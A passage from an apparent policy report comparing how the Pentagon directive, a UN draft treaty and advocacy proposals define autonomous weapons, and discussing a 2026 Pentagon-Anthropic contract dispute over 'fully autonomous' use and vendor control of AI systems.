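The committee's bill hadn't reached the Senate floor in June, and its later progress is unclear. It probably wasn't law by the end of November, because the committee's draft would also mandate a command for robotic and autonomous systems, and the Pentagon memo that Vincent obtained, dated November 30, still included plans in case Congress passed no legislation for one.

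### A treaty and the UN wording

Human Rights Watch thinks national rules aren't enough. It wants a treaty that would ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, ban autonomous weapons that target people, and regulate all other autonomous weapons so that people keep meaningful control. When Human Rights Watch reviewed the directive in 2023, more than 70 countries considered a treaty necessary and achievable. The United States opposed negotiating new law. Its 2021 proposal for a voluntary code of conduct won little support.

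*Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, by drones that operators could no longer control. Developers had trained the drones to find fuel canisters. One exploded near people running for shelter and killed three of them. Under the directive, such a drone would be autonomous because fuel canisters are a class of target. A ban limited to autonomous weapons that target people might not have covered it, since the drones were looking for objects. The treaty's first ban, on weapons without meaningful human control, would be more likely to cover it.

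None of these treaty rules clearly covers the drone that waits for a tap. They apply to autonomous weapons, so a government that counts the tap as selection could say its drone falls outside the treaty, even if the drone marks people. How a treaty describes selection would therefore matter as much as what it bans. The table compares the directive's wording with that of the June 2026 draft from the UN talks, as Sari reports it, and with two of the proposals.

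| Text | What makes a weapon autonomous | How it describes the human choice of target |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 directive | It can "select and engage" | A "determination" that the target is to be engaged |
| 2023 directive | It can "select and engage" | An "identification" of the target for engagement |
| UN draft | It can "identify, select, and engage" | A responsible person "determines" the specific target |
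| CSIS proposal | It is "capable of selecting and engaging" | No description |
| Human Rights Watch proposal, first ban | It selects and engages "by [its] nature" without meaningful human control | Meaningful human control |

The UN draft lists identifying and selecting separately. This helps defenders of the semi-autonomous label, because under the draft a detector that labels a vehicle has identified it but not selected it. If the directive restored "determination" to move closer to the draft, the Pentagon's existing weapons would probably stay in the same categories.

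The draft's third verb also narrows its definition, because a government could keep a weapon outside it by giving a person any one of the three tasks. Suppose an analyst labels every tank in a valley as hostile, and a drone later decides by itself which one to attack. Read literally, the draft might not cover the drone, because a person identified the tanks. Under the directive, the drone would be autonomous unless the tanks formed a specific group that an operator had selected. Reading "select" broadly, as Sari proposes, would not settle this case by itself, because the draft would still list identification as a separate requirement.

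### "Fully autonomous" as a contract term

Companies that supply AI can also try to restrict its use by contract, and in early 2026 this turned a question about definitions into a public dispute. In January Hegseth ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), President Trump told federal agencies on February 27 to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

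The directive has no "fully autonomous" category. If a contract used the term to mean what the directive calls an autonomous weapon system, it would cover defenses that a crew supervises and can stop. Those defenses would be excluded if the term meant a weapon with no human involvement after launch. Neither meaning would cover the drone that always waits for a tap. The two-mode drone is harder to classify because a contract could follow the directive and treat the whole weapon as autonomous, or restrict only the mode that works without approval. A model that proposes targets at a headquarters raises another question because it contributes to attacks but isn't part of a weapon.

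"Any lawful use" avoids these questions by removing the restriction. US policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service points out, so a vendor that accepts the phrase accepts their use in principle. Tying the contract to the directive's definitions would set a clearer limit, but the Pentagon could change that limit by revising the directive, unless the contract specified the 2023 wording.

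NSPM-11 leaves companies little power to enforce a limit themselves. The White House told agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also told them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law permits and with limited exceptions. Before signing, a company could still negotiate over what "fully autonomous" means, but it couldn't simply switch its software off if it later believed that operators were approving the software's proposals without checking them.
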